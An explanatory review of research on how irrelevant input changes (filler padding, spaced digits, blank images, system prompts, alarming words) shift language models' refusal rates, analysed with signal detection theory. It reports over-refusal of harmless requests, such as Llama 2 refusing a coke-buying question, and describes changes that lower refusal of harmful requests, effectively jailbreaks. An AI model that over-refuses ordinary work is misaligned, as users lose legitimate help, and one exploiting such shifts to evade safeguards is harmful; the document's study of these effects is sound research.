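# How formatting, padding, length and position shift refusal in language models

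## What it means for an irrelevant change to shift refusal

A language model refuses a request when it declines to carry it out, usually with a short apology. Developers train models to do this for requests whose answers could hurt someone. Researchers measure the behaviour with a refusal rate, the share of a set of requests that a model declines. A judge, who may be a person but is more often another language model, decides which replies count as refusals. The rate depends on what the requests ask for, but several experiments have found that it also changes when the request stays the same and something around it changes. Adding filler text, putting spaces between digits, lengthening the input or attaching a blank picture makes some models refuse more and others refuse less.

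### How models learn to refuse

Models learn to refuse late in training. They first learn to continue text, and then to be helpful, which can make them readier to help with harmful requests too. To counter this, developers fine-tune them on example conversations. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard recipe as harmful queries paired with refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues in which refusals made up about 5% of the training examples, and that was often enough for safe replies to about 95% of toxic prompts. The refusals also tend to be formulaic. In the safety dataset that Kim and Kim (2026) analyzed in *Refuse without Refusal*, most replies combine a stock statement of refusal with a reason for it.

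Reinforcement learning follows fine-tuning. The model writes replies, a scoring system grades them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For years the grade for a sensitive request depended on whether the model had correctly complied or correctly refused. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI replaced that scheme for GPT-5. The newer reward multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score, and the model learns three kinds of reply: a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. *ALTSTEER* (2026) still describes plain refusal training as the most common approach, with growing work on replies that explain and redirect.

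A company can also add a filter outside the model. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes defences inside the model, such as refusal training, from those outside it, such as programs that screen inputs and outputs. The user may not be able to tell which kind blocked the request.

Refusal can go wrong in two ways. Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request or, in the definition *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) adopts, declining to help when a safe and plausible answer exists. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta's Llama 2 once treated a question about where to buy a can of coke as a question about drugs. Under its original system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator places before the conversation), the model fully refused 38% of the paper's harmless questions and partly refused another 21.6%. The opposite error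 is answering a harmful request, and an input that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse is a jailbreak. People usually write jailbreaks on purpose, but the definition does not require intent, so a blank image attached by accident would qualify if it had that effect.

### Tokens, context and templates

Models process text as tokens, which are short chunks such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. Different models split the same text differently. Open Qwen models treat each digit as its own token. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) inferred from token counts that Claude models split long numbers into groups of three digits. Adding spaces between the digits leaves the number unchanged for a human reader but gives the model a different sequence of tokens.

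Context length is the number of tokens in the input, including instructions, earlier conversation and documents. Every model has a maximum context length. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested four models with maximums ranging from 128,000 tokens for DeepSeek-V3.1 to two million for Grok 4 Fast.

Chat systems also wrap the user's text in fixed markers, called template tokens, that show where a turn begins and ends and where the reply should start. Users don't type these tokens, and some sit between the end of the request and the first word of the answer.

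### Which changes count as irrelevant

A content-independent change alters the input without changing what is asked or how harmful the request is. Desyatirikov came across something close to an example while looking for hidden statistical marks in the output of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Each request contained an unfinished sentence that included a forty-digit number, and the model had to complete it with one of four fruits. When the digits were run together, the service refused none of 2,304 requests. When a space followed every digit, it refused 3,875 of 8,840, or 43.8%.

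Even this case has flaws. The spaced version included an extra instruction to write the digits together in the answer. Two of the ten sentence openings accounted for a disproportionate share of the refusals, and the run with compact numbers left those two out, so 43.8% overstates the gap. The refusals were empty replies with the category "cyber", which suggests that a filter made the decision, possibly without any input from the model.

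Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested two cleaner cases in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*. They attached a plain white picture to requests that never mention a picture and, in a separate condition, put a neutral passage, repeated 37 times, before the request. Neither addition contains a task or any information about the user's purpose.

Padding, material added to an input only to make it longer, is not always clearly irrelevant to the request. Hadeliya and colleagues placed four kinds before or after the task: random tokens, unrelated fiction, Wikipedia articles on the task's topic, and descriptions of other tasks. Random tokens and fiction fit the definition of an irrelevant change well. An article about fraud fits it less well when the request is to commit fraud, and descriptions of other tasks arguably change what the user is asking for.

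System prompts are even more doubtful as irrelevant changes, because they instruct the model. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) held the user's request fixed and varied the system prompt, but some of its prompts told the model to refuse risky requests, so more refusal under those prompts shows the model following instructions. Personas and framings have a similar problem, because they give the model information about what the reply is for. *DeflectBench* (2026) asked models for fallacious arguments under seven framings and found that refusal fell to near zero under the coach framing. Most of those replies openly labelled the fallacy, which made them teaching examples, and these are different from unmarked manipulation and probably less harmful.

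Paraphrases are less reliable examples of irrelevant changes than they seem. Yuan and colleagues show OpenAI's o3 answering one wording of a technical question about pyrotechnics and refusing another that sought the same information. They describe the refused wording as slightly more openly malicious. People disagree about whether to judge harm by the information requested or by the apparent intent, so they can also disagree about whether the two wordings were equally harmful. Evidence from filler, blank images and spacing therefore deserves more weight than evidence from prompts, personas and rewordings.

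### Request sets and labels

Most of the experiments draw on five public collections.

- OR-Bench has 80,000 harmless requests that sound risky. A language model wrote harmful prompts and rewrote them as harmless ones, and three other models voted on whether the results were safe. Its "Hard-1K" subset holds 1,319 requests that at least three large or recent models refused, and a companion set holds 655 harmful requests.
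- XSTest has 250 handwritten harmless questions and 200 harmful counterparts, which Röttger and colleagues made by changing as few words as possible.
- HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours in seven categories, from cybercrime to copyright violation. Text alone is enough for 400 of them, and the rest involve an image.
- AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released in 2023, consists of plainly harmful requests and was one of the models for HarmBench.
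- AgentHarm, from Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024), in *AgentHarm*, tests agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as web search. Its public test portion has 176 harmful samples built from 44 tasks.

OR-Bench-Hard-1K consists of requests chosen because models had refused them, so a refusal rate of 40% on that set is weak evidence of how often ordinary users get refused. The set is still good for detecting shifts, because requests that a model only narrowly refuses or answers are most likely to switch from one to the other.

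Studies differ in what they count as a refusal. Röttger and colleagues count a reply that only suggests alternatives as a full refusal, while Gupta and Tanwisuth call it "safe help" and count it as a non-refusal. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, sorts replies into four grades, from full refusal to full compliance, and then merges them into two. These differences make absolute refusal rates hard to compare across studies, and increasingly so as models learn to give partial answers. It is safer to compare changes in refusal rate within one study that uses one judge.

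### Two numbers in place of one

A model's refusal rate can change because the model has become better or worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or because it has become more or less likely to refuse requests of either kind. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise, separates these two causes.

Suppose that every request produces a score inside the model, higher for requests that look more harmful, and that the model refuses whenever the score passes a bar. The scores of harmless requests form one bell curve and those of harmful requests another, equally wide and further to the right. The distance between the centres of the curves is the sensitivity, written d'. The position of the bar, measured from the midpoint between the two centres, is the refusal threshold, written c. Let H be the share of harmful requests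 that the model refuses and F the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Then

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

where z converts a share into a distance on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is about 1.28 and z(30%) is about −0.52. A lower c means that the model refuses more. Because z is infinite at 0% and 100%, both Zhang and colleagues and Gupta and Tanwisuth add half a refusal to each count and one request to each total. Zhang and colleagues also reverse the sign when they report a change, so that a positive threshold shift means more refusal.

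A hypothetical model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and 30% of harmless ones has a d' of 1.282 + 0.524, or about 1.81, and a c of about −0.38. The table shows three ways its behavior could change.

| | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| Threshold shift of +0.4 | 95% | 45% | 1.81 | −0.78 |
| Sensitivity falls | 80% | 47% | 0.90 | −0.38 |
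| Sensitivity rises | 95% | 18% | 2.60 | −0.38 |

The refusal rate on only harmless or only harmful requests can't show whether a model's threshold or its sensitivity has changed. In one case, refusals of harmless requests rise from 30% to 45% because the model has become stricter with all requests. In the other, they rise to 47% because it has become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and it now lets through twice as many harmful requests as before. A researcher who tested only harmless requests would call both over-refusal. Similarly, a rise from 90% to 95% in refusals of harmful requests could come from a lower threshold, which would make the model refuse more harmless requests too, or from higher sensitivity, which would make it refuse fewer of them.

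The table also shows why percentage points mislead. The same threshold shift of +0.4 adds 5 points to one set and 15 to the other, because the first set started at 90% and had less room to rise.

The method assumes equal bell curves, and d' depends on how hard the chosen requests are. Gupta and Tanwisuth add that d' describes how well a model's refusals separate harmful from harmless requests, which may not match what the model detects. A model might detect harm and answer anyway. To check for that, researchers look for two patterns in the model's internal state. A harm signal separates harmful from harmless requests, and a refusal signal separates requests the model will refuse from those it will answer.

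### Three meanings of "in both directions"

Writers often say that irrelevant changes shift refusal in both directions, and the phrase covers three different findings.

It can mean that different models move opposite ways. When Hadeliya and colleagues added 200,000 random tokens to harmful agent tasks, GPT-4.1-nano went from refusing about 5% to refusing about 40%, while Grok 4 Fast, which began at about 80%, refused far less. (How much less is unclear: their abstract gives about 10% and their discussion of the results says the rate halved.)

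The effect on refusal can also reverse within a single model as the input gets longer. GPT-4.1-nano refused less at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000. DeepSeek-V3.1's refusal rate dipped slightly up to 50,000 tokens, then jumped as the input neared its maximum length. A study that tested only one length would have reported an increase or a decrease and missed the reversal.

The remaining meaning is that the same change moves a model's refusal rates for harmless and harmful requests in opposite directions, as in the two table rows where only sensitivity changes. This is the only pattern that is enough on its own to show that sensitivity has changed. Detecting it requires testing both kinds of request, as Zhang and colleagues did in the blank-image study, so it can't be detected from AgentHarm's harmful tasks alone.

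### Three senses in which refusal can track harm

Discrimination is the weakest sense: the model refuses harmful requests more often than harmless ones, so that d' is above zero.

Invariance means that irrelevant changes to a request do not change whether the model refuses it. A steady refusal rate does not establish invariance, because changes on individual requests can cancel out. For example, padding could make a model refuse fifty requests it used to answer and answer fifty it used to refuse, leaving the rate unchanged. Some decisions also differ between two runs of an identical input, so a fair test needs a repeat run for comparison.

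Refusal depends causally on harm if changing only the harm in a request changes the model's answer. XSTest comes closest to testing this, with pairs such as killing a Python process and killing a person. But changing the harm in these pairs also changes a word, and a model could react to the word instead. Gondil's 300 requests, graded in five levels of harm with two paraphrases each, rely less on any single wording, but requests at different levels differ in more than their harm.

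A model can have some of these properties without the others. One that refuses every request containing the word "kill" would discriminate, as long as the word is more common in harmful requests, and would be invariant to blank images and filler. But its refusals would not causally depend on harm, as its refusal of the Python question would show. The invented model with the threshold shift of +0.4 fails invariance, since more than one in seven harmless requests switched between refusal and compliance, yet its d' is still 1.81 and it refuses harmful requests about twice as often as harmless ones. A content-independent shift shows that a model lacks invariance, but not whether it has discrimination or causal dependence. Discrimination can be calculated from H and F after the change, but to test causal dependence, someone would have to run matched pairs like XSTest's both with and without the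 irrelevant material.

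## The view that refusal follows learned cues rather than harm

Safety training pairs harmful requests with refusals, but those requests also share topics, verbs, polite phrases and sentence structures. The training data does not mark which of these features justified the refusal, so a model can learn to refuse in response to any of them. On this view, a model refuses when a request resembles those it was trained to refuse. Such a model could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones well, because the cues usually accompany harm, but the harm itself would not cause its refusals.

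### The harmless parts of harmful requests

Xue and colleagues illustrate the argument with a request for help making a fake testimonial video, in which actors pose as real customers. Asking for help, creating a video and endorsing a product are all harmless without the deception. But a training example that pairs the whole request with a refusal also pairs these harmless elements with a refusal, and Xue and colleagues call such elements refusal triggers.

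They extracted the triggers from a safety dataset with GPT-4o, which listed the harmless events in each harmful request and then changed the request as little as possible to remove everything harmful. If GPT-4o declined to answer the result, they ran the extraction again. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving them "legally and securely". The method therefore sometimes adds reassuring words as well as removing harmful ones, which should, if anything, make models less likely to refuse the triggers.

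The clearest result comes from an "uncensored" version of Llama 3. It refused only 3.6% of the triggers before fine-tuning, and 71% after fine-tuning on a mix of refused harmful requests and answered ordinary ones. GPT-4o also reworded the triggers in three steps, each further from the originals. The fine-tuned model refused 45% of the furthest rewordings, which drop several details. Llama 2's refusal rate fell similarly after fine-tuning, from 67% of the triggers to 32% of the furthest rewordings. This is weaker evidence because Llama 2 already refused 22% of the triggers and only 3% of the furthest rewordings before fine-tuning.

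Xue and colleagues then recorded Llama 2's internal state at the last token of each request in Koala, a set of ordinary chat requests, and measured how closely that state matched the states for the nearest triggers. Harmless requests that the model refused lay closer to the triggers than those it answered. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a trigger is a near-copy of a harmful request. Anything close to the trigger is probably also close to the harmful original, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

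The proposed fix is better evidence that refusal follows learned cues, because it changes the cue. Developers usually mix general instructions into safety training to keep the model from refusing everything. Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 such instructions from the Alpaca dataset with 248 triggers paired with helpful answers. The table gives refusal rates for the uncensored Llama 3, with harmful requests taken from SORRY-Bench.

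| Safety training | Everyday requests refused (Koala) | Risky-sounding harmless requests refused (OR-Bench-Hard-1K) | Harmful requests refused (SORRY-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 17% | 14% |
| Refusals plus Alpaca | 57% | 99.9% | 98.6% |
| Refusals plus answered triggers | 21% | 59% | 92% |

The fix cut over-refusal sharply, but the model answered 8% of harmful requests instead of 1.4%. With reinforcement learning in place of fine-tuning, it answered 25% instead of 8%. Xue and colleagues write that their method brings over-refusal below its level before safety training, but their own fine-tuning results, in the first and last rows, contradict this.

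When d' and c are calculated from these rates with Koala as the harmless set, switching from Alpaca to triggers raises d' only from about 2.0 to 2.2, while c rises from −1.2 to −0.3. Most of that improvement comes from the model becoming less strict with all requests. With OR-Bench-Hard-1K as the harmless set, d' rises from about −0.8 to 1.2, so the model gets better at telling harmless requests that sound risky from harmful ones. The cue view explains this gain in d' well, but it explains less of the general drop in strictness. These figures are rough because the sets come from different sources and some rates are close to 100%.

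### What the stock apology teaches

Models can also learn cues from the form of the training replies. Kim and Kim took 256 harmful requests with refusals, split each refusal into its stock statement and its reason, and trained four base models on different combinations. A base model has learned to continue text but has had no instruction or safety training, so previously learned refusals could not affect the comparison.

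The models went on to refuse 51% to 63% of XSTest's harmless questions when the replies contained both parts, but only 25% to 35% when the replies contained just the reason. Both ranges run high because the judge counted evasive half-answers as refusals. Safety barely changed. On two sets of plainly harmful requests, the reason-only models complied at most 6% of the time and the others at most 3%. The reason-only replies were longer than bare statements, but the advantage remained when each was cut to its first sentence, which was about as long as a statement. It also held for models from 2 billion to 72 billion parameters.

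Kim and Kim argue that an apology has this effect because a fixed opening is easy to attach to surface features. A model can learn to produce the same sentence whenever a request contains a word like "kill", but producing the right reason requires identifying what the request is about. Two variations tested on Llama 3.1 support this explanation. Putting a fixed polite greeting, with no hint of refusal, before each reason raised refusal of the harmless XSTest questions from 29% to 56%, compared with 61% for the stock statement. Replacing the stock statement with fifteen differently worded ones lowered refusal from 61% to 45%. Using the same opening each time seems to matter at least as much as the opening's meaning.

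Kim and Kim also planted a cue in the training data, using five common keywords from the 256 harmful requests: drug, kill, money, steal and shoot. In each of five training runs, they added the stock statement only to the roughly 51 replies whose request contained one chosen keyword. The other replies contained only reasons. They then tested each model on 50 harmless questions per keyword. In all five runs, compliance for the chosen keyword was 6 to 24 percentage points lower than with the reason-only model.

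The 24-point fall for "money" overstates the keyword's effect. Compliance on the money questions dropped from 60% to 42% in the four runs that planted a different word, and to 36% when "money" was planted, so only about 6 points, or three questions out of fifty, are specific to the keyword. "Shoot" is the clearest case, with compliance at 72% in its own run and between 88% and 90% in all the others. The effects are modest, but they go in the same direction for all five words, and the researchers chose the cue, so this is the most direct evidence that training can tie refusal to a word, regardless of what the user requests.

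### Measuring single words

Models that companies and labs have already trained also react to single words. In *EVOREFUSE*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) traced over-refusals to models reacting to sensitive keywords while ignoring their context. However, the researchers had generated many of their test requests by adding sensitive words, which biases the result. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) measured the effect more carefully in eight open models of up to 27 billion parameters.

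In their first experiment, the researchers inserted one alarming but unrelated word into harmful requests that the models sometimes answered. When the word came at the end of the request, it raised refusal by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. When the researchers asked one of the models, Qwen3.5-4B, in a separate chat which word was there by accident, it often identified the right one, but it still refused those requests more often.

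The second experiment swapped words instead of adding them. In harmless requests that a model refused, the researchers replaced one influential word with a synonym that had no harmful association, and refusal fell by 3 to 28 points. Swapping an unimportant word changed it by 2 points at most. However, the synonyms often changed the meaning of the request. One independent model judged that only 61% of the rewritten requests still asked for the same thing, and a second accepted 79%. Among the swaps that both accepted, refusal fell by 2 to 16 points, which is the safer estimate. The corresponding fall for harmful requests was 1 to 10 points, so a model that relies on wording can also answer requests it should refuse.

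To rank the whole vocabulary, Zhang and colleagues first measured how alarming words change a model's internal state. They appended alarming words to 96 requests, then neutral words of the same length to the same requests, and took the difference between the resulting states at the last two template tokens before the answer. The differences pointed in largely the same direction whichever alarming word was used. Adding this common difference to a model's internal state raised refusal on unaltered requests by 4 to 39 points, so it plays some causal role in refusal. The researchers then appended 71,583 words, one at a time, to harmless requests that Qwen3.5-4B refused, and recorded how far each word moved the state in that direction.

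Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crime ranked highest, and words for a literary tone ranked lowest. The ranking also predicted behaviour on new requests that Qwen3.5-4B refused about half the time. Words from the bottom 1% lowered refusal by 17 points, and words from the top 1% raised it by 37. Words the researchers chose by hand to suggest an educational or professional purpose did not lower refusal. This seems to count against the idea that models weigh harm, since purpose bears on harm and tone mostly doesn't. Still, a single stray word hardly states a purpose, and a tone word changes the answer itself, because the model then writes in that tone.

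Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a larger gap in the argument, which is that none of their experiments shows that safety training created the sensitivity. Kim and Kim showed training creating a word cue, but only in their own small fine-tuning runs. No one has connected the two findings by tracking the word rankings through a real safety-training run.

### The first tokens of the answer

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, found a cue made of punctuation and spacing, which is much closer to a content-independent change than a cue made of words. They worked with the base version of Olmo-3-7B, whose training data the Allen Institute for AI has published. They supplied the first few tokens of the model's answer, let it continue, and compared two openings that contained the same word and differed only in the punctuation and whitespace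 around it.

Switching from one opening to the other raised the model's refusal rate on XSTest's harmful requests from 38% to 82% and lowered it on the harmless ones from 9% to 4%. As a result, d', which measures how well refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones, rose from about 1.0 to 2.6. The share of answers to harmful requests that contained harmful content fell from 42% to 0.2%.

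Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training text. The second opening resembles the way written-out reasoning begins in Olmo's data, and after it the model discussed the request at length before answering (roughly 600 tokens, against 140 after the first). To test the explanation directly for mathematics, they took a word that often begins worked solutions, replaced it with "chicken" throughout part of the training data, and retrained the model. When its answers began with "chicken", the retrained model scored 37% on a set of maths problems, compared with 2% for a model trained on the unedited data. They did not run the equivalent experiment for refusal.

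The result partly supports the cue view, since it shows that a trivial layout feature can control refusal through an association in the training data. But the feature seems to have triggered a way of answering that made refusal follow harm more closely, so refusal can depend on a learned cue and still respond to harm. The effect also depends on the model, as a similar opening lowered refusal of harmful requests in two Qwen3 base models. An opening that apologized had the effect Kim and Kim would expect, with Olmo refusing 99% of harmful requests and 89% of harmless ones.

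### Kwon's test of harm against wording

The best reply to the cue view is in Kwon (2026), *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, a paper mostly about forcing a model to begin its answer agreeably. Evidence about alarming words is hard to interpret because harmful requests tend to contain them. Kwon therefore sorted requests into four groups of 120 by whether they were harmful and whether they used alarming words, and fixed the list of trigger words before looking at the results. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused them as follows.

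| | Alarming wording | Plain wording |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless | 59% | 8% |

None of the harmful requests without trigger words got through, whereas some should have if those words drove refusal. Alarming wording clearly affected how often harmless requests were refused, but harmless requests that sounded alarming were still refused less often than harmful ones that didn't. Kwon concludes that refusal depends mainly on harm and to a smaller extent on wording.

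The top row is weak evidence because of a ceiling effect. When a model refuses everything in both groups, wording could have a sizeable influence that doesn't show in the refusal rates, because they can't rise above 100%. The same problem undermines the regression that Kwon reports, which gives harm a weight of 5.12 and wording a weight of 2.20. If a model refuses every harmful request, the best-fitting weight for harm is infinite, so 5.12 reflects the settings of the fitting procedure and not the strength of the effect.

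Kwon saw the ceiling problem and repeated the test on SmolLM2-1.7B, which refuses less. That model refused 66% of the harmful requests with trigger words, 59% of the harmful requests without them, and 12% of the harmless requests that sounded alarming. The 47-point gap between the last two groups is the most telling result, because it shows that harm without trigger words drew more refusals than alarming wording without harm. The 7-point effect of trigger words is less certain than Kwon suggests. With 120 requests in each group, the margin of error is about 12 points, so the true effect could be zero or nearly 20 points.

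The comparison also depends on where the requests came from. The two harmful groups contain different requests from AdvBench, sorted by whether they happened to include a listed word. No request was edited, although Kwon describes the harmful ones as having their trigger words stripped. The group without listed words includes a request about destroying a boss's car, which still sounds alarming. The harmless groups come from two separate collections, XSTest and Alpaca, which differ in much more than vocabulary. Kwon accepts that, for this reason, the gap between 59% and 8% is an upper limit on the effect of wording.

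Kwon counts it as a strength that both harmful groups come from AdvBench, because this holds style and phrasing steady. But this also makes the test weaker against the refusal triggers that Xue and colleagues describe, because those triggers are harmless features that harmful requests share, such as their phrasing, and the test leaves them in place. The test counts against a crude version of the cue view, in which the model scans for a list of bad words, but it doesn't rule out a subtler version, in which the model recognizes the general style of a harmful request.

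Kwon initially leaned towards the cue view but later withdrew the interpretation behind it. In an earlier analysis that used only XSTest, the model's harm and refusal signals were almost unrelated, with a similarity of about 0.1 on a scale where 1 means identical. Kwon took this to mean that refusal relied on a feature separate from harm. But on XSTest, refusal and harm differ mainly when the model refuses harmless prompts, so the refusal signal had partly picked up alarming wording. In the four-group test, the refusal signal was closer to harm (0.34) than to wording (0.13).

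Both models in this test are tiny by current standards, with fewer than 2 billion parameters, and larger ones may rely on wording either less or more. Results from the larger models that Zhang and colleagues studied give some support for less reliance. "Kill" is the most influential word in both the safe and the unsafe XSTest questions, yet an internal measure built from alarming words separated the two kinds of question almost perfectly, so the measure also registered the context around those words.

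### From words to spacing and padding

The cue view predicts that a change that leaves a request's content intact should affect refusal if it adds, removes or breaks up a feature that the model associates with refusal, and should have little effect otherwise. The effect should differ between models because their training data differ. It should also be possible to remove the effect by adding harmless examples that contain the cue to the training data, as Xue and colleagues did with their triggers.

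The second prediction fits what researchers have seen, including the opposite effects of long padding on GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, but most other explanations also allow for differences between models. The first prediction is harder to square with the effects of length. The effect of padding on GPT-4.1-nano partly reversed as the input grew, and it isn't obvious what learned cue would be present at one length and missing at another. The effect of blank images is also hard to explain, unless training happened to pair pictures with refusals. To be worth testing, the view has to name the cue in advance, because an unnoticed association could be proposed to explain any result.

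Evidence about words can't fill this gap because alarming words, unlike padding, are usually relevant to the request. In ordinary text, a request containing the word "bomb" is more likely to be harmful than one without it, so even a model that only estimated harm should react to the word. Models also treat added words as part of the request. When Zhang and colleagues appended highly ranked words to harmless requests, 98.6% of the resulting refusals addressed the added word as something the user had asked for. A space between two digits or a long stretch of random tokens gives the model no comparable information about what the user wants.

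The first-token experiment avoids that objection because punctuation carries no information about harm. But the researchers used a base model and wrote the beginning of its answer themselves, whereas someone who pads or respaces a request changes only the text before the answer. A closer test would adapt Kim and Kim's planted-keyword design to formatting. Researchers would attach the stock refusal only to training requests with, say, unusual spacing, then check whether the model starts refusing harmless requests with the same spacing. A positive result would show that a model can learn a layout cue. To show that a model already in use had learned one, researchers would also have to find the matching pattern in its training data, which for most commercial models only the developer can inspect.

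## The view that refusal follows harm but its threshold moves

On the threshold view, a model ranks requests by harm reasonably well, but an irrelevant change to the prompt raises or lowers the threshold above which it refuses. The change could have this effect even if training never linked it to danger. Requests near the threshold then switch between refusal and compliance, so the model fails invariance. It still discriminates between more and less harmful requests because their ranking stays the same.

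Much of the evidence for learned cues is compatible with this view, because a cue that pushes every request equally towards refusal has the same effect as a lower threshold. The two views differ on whether the model ranks requests by harm itself or by features that tend to accompany harm, such as an alarming style. Refusal rates can't distinguish between them, since a threshold moving along a scale of alarming style would produce the same rates.

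Refusal rates seem to rise roughly with the harmfulness of the request. In the graded set from *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, models refused 0.3% of the borderline requests and 57% of the likely harmful ones.

### Safety prompts as an early case

*On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024) examines why models refuse harmful requests more often when given a safety prompt, a standing instruction to be careful. The prompt might help a model recognize harm, or the model might already recognize it and the prompt might only make it more likely to refuse.

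To find out, they generated 100 harmful and 100 harmless "how to" questions of similar length, in pairs that share a verb, such as capturing a person and capturing precious moments on camera. They gave these to eight open chat models of about 7 billion parameters. The models' internal states separated the two kinds of question even without a safety prompt. Adding one tended to move the states for both kinds in a direction associated with more refusal, without noticeably widening the separation.

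Vicuna 1.5 fits a threshold shift almost exactly. With Llama 2's safety prompt, the share of harmful questions it answered fell from 21% to 5%, and the share of harmless questions it refused rose from 1% to 8%. These rates give a d' that stays at about 3.0 and a c that falls from 0.7 to −0.1. Orca 2 fits less well. The share of harmful questions it answered fell from 54% to 2%, while the share of harmless ones it refused rose only from 0% to 4%, so d' rises from about 2.5 to 3.7. These values are rough because Zheng and colleagues used different methods to detect refusals of harmful and harmless questions.

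### Thirteen models and 72 system prompts

Gupta and Tanwisuth ran a much larger test. They wrote system prompts in eight families, each of which sets a different priority:

- Answer: be directly helpful.
- Refuse: put safety first.
- Clarify: ask when the user's intent is unclear.
- Evidence: answer only with enough information.
- Hierarchy: obey higher-priority instructions.
- Source Isolation: treat quoted text as data.
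- Safe Help: offer a safe version of what the user wants.
- Transform: process supplied text without obeying it.

Each prompt family had three levels of clarity. Vague prompts only named the priority, explicit ones specified when it applied, and the clearest also included instructions for uncertain cases. With three wordings at each level, this made 72 prompts. The requests for each model stayed the same across all prompts.

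Ten open models received 600 harmful requests from HarmBench and XSTest, plus XSTest's 250 harmless requests. The three frontier models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received only 28 to 30 XSTest requests each because of the cost.

The table gives effect sizes as partial eta squared, the share of variation that a factor accounts for after excluding the other factors' contributions. The values in a column can therefore add up to more than 1.

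| What varied | Effect on the refusal threshold (c) | Effect on sensitivity (d') |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.942 | 0.914 |
| Prompt family | 0.286 | 0.080 |
| Clarity | 0.188 | 0.014 (not significant) |

Both measures varied far more between models than between prompts. Among the ten open models, average d' ranged from 0.98 to 3.02. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.08, but on so few requests that a few different replies could change the figure considerably.

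Switching from Answer prompts to Refuse prompts mainly moved the threshold (c). Its average fell from 0.553 to 0.302, and all 13 models refused more readily with Refuse prompts. For a model with a sensitivity (d') of 2.4, that shift would raise refusals of harmful requests from about 74% to 82% and refusals of harmless ones from about 4% to 7%.

Average d' ranged from 2.25 under Evidence to 2.46 under Answer, a gap of 0.21. The effect on the threshold, c, was a little over twice as large when both are measured as shifts in z-scores. A change of 0.25 in c moves both z-scores by 0.25, whereas a change of 0.21 in d' can come from moving each by about 0.1 in opposite directions. The effect on the threshold was also more consistent, since the direction of the differences in d' varied between models.

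The Refuse prompts instruct the model to refuse unsafe requests, and some explicitly warn against refusing harmless ones. A model that could tell the two apart and followed the prompt would refuse more harmful requests but no more harmless ones, which would raise its d'. Yet average d' was no higher under Refuse than under Answer, so the instruction seems to have mostly increased refusal in general.

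The effect of clarity is harder to interpret because the clearer prompts also mention refusal more often. The vague Answer prompts, for example, contain nothing about refusing harmful requests, while one of the clearest includes an instruction to refuse clearly harmful ones. Average c fell from 0.506 with vague prompts to 0.435 with explicit ones and 0.363 with the clearest, while d' barely changed. Some of the trend in c probably comes from the added refusal instructions.

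The main result holds without the three frontier models, which had small samples. With them excluded, the effect of prompt family was 0.360 on the threshold and 0.063 on sensitivity.

Labelling is a bigger worry. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged the replies without seeing the requests, and one human rater agreed with the final labels on 72 of 105 replies. Most disagreements concerned safe help, and many of these don't affect the analysis, which counts both safe help and full compliance as non-refusals. But the judge labelled six replies as refusals when the rater called them safe help.

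Merging all the non-refusals also hides whether a model complied or asked for clarification. Across all the study's requests, including a third set about conflicting instructions, Clarify prompts raised the share of replies that asked for clarification to 47%, from 32% under the other families. If a model asks a question instead of refusing a harmful request, its refusal rate falls even though it has provided nothing harmful. That may be why d' was relatively low under Clarify prompts (2.28).

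The larger problem is that system prompts are instructions. The study shows that asking a model for more or less caution can move its threshold with little change in sensitivity (d'). Long filler might work differently, for instance by making the request harder to read, which would lower d'.

### Moving a threshold by changing the weights

If threshold and sensitivity are separate, it should be possible to change one inside a model without changing the other. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* for the decision of whether using a tool makes sense, which is unrelated to refusing harmful requests.

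Dong and colleagues asked models whether using a tool would be wise in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room or in a dangerously wet one. They used a fixed rule to score how much closer the tool would bring each situation to normal, then plotted how often a model said "Yes" against this score. The steepness of the fitted curve is the model's sensitivity, and the score at which the curve crosses 50% is its threshold for acting. A model with a lower threshold says "Yes" more readily.

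They measured 44 open models this way and then altered four. In each of the four, they found a direction in the internal state that separated the questions the model answered "Yes" from those it answered "No". Adding that direction gave them a steered copy that answered "Yes" more readily. They then trained the original model to match the steered copy's answers on 940 questions, which built the change into the weights and made steering unnecessary. The table shows results on questions held back from training.

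| Model | Sensitivity before and after | Threshold for acting before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47, 0.55 | +2.33, −2.11 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75, 0.73 | +1.88, +0.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.36, 0.35 | +2.17, +0.30 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.59, 0.42 | +3.47, +0.19 |

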